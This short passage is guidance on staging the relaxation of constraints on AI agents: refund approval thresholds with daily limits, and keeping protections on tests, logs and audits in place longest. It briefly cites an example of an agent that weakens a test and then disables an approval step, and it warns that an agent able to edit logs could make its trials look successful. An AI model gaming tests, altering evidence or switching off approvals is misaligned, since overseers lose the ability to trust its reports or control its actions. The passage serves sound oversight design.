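A team should keep the approval requirement for irreversible actions longer than other constraints, and can loosen it by exempting actions below a set amount. For example, an agent might issue refunds of up to $20 without approval, with a daily limit on total refunds to contain the damage from a repeated mistake.

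The protections around tests, logs and audits should be removed last, if at all. An edited log may be harder to notice than a payment to the wrong person, which will probably show up in the accounts, even though the edit may look less serious. If an agent can change the evidence, every later trial may appear successful whatever the agent does, and the rule for restoring constraints will never take effect. Gertler and colleagues' example of an agent that first weakens a test and later switches off an approval step shows why the order matters. Removing these protections also rarely gains much, because they do little to slow the agent down.
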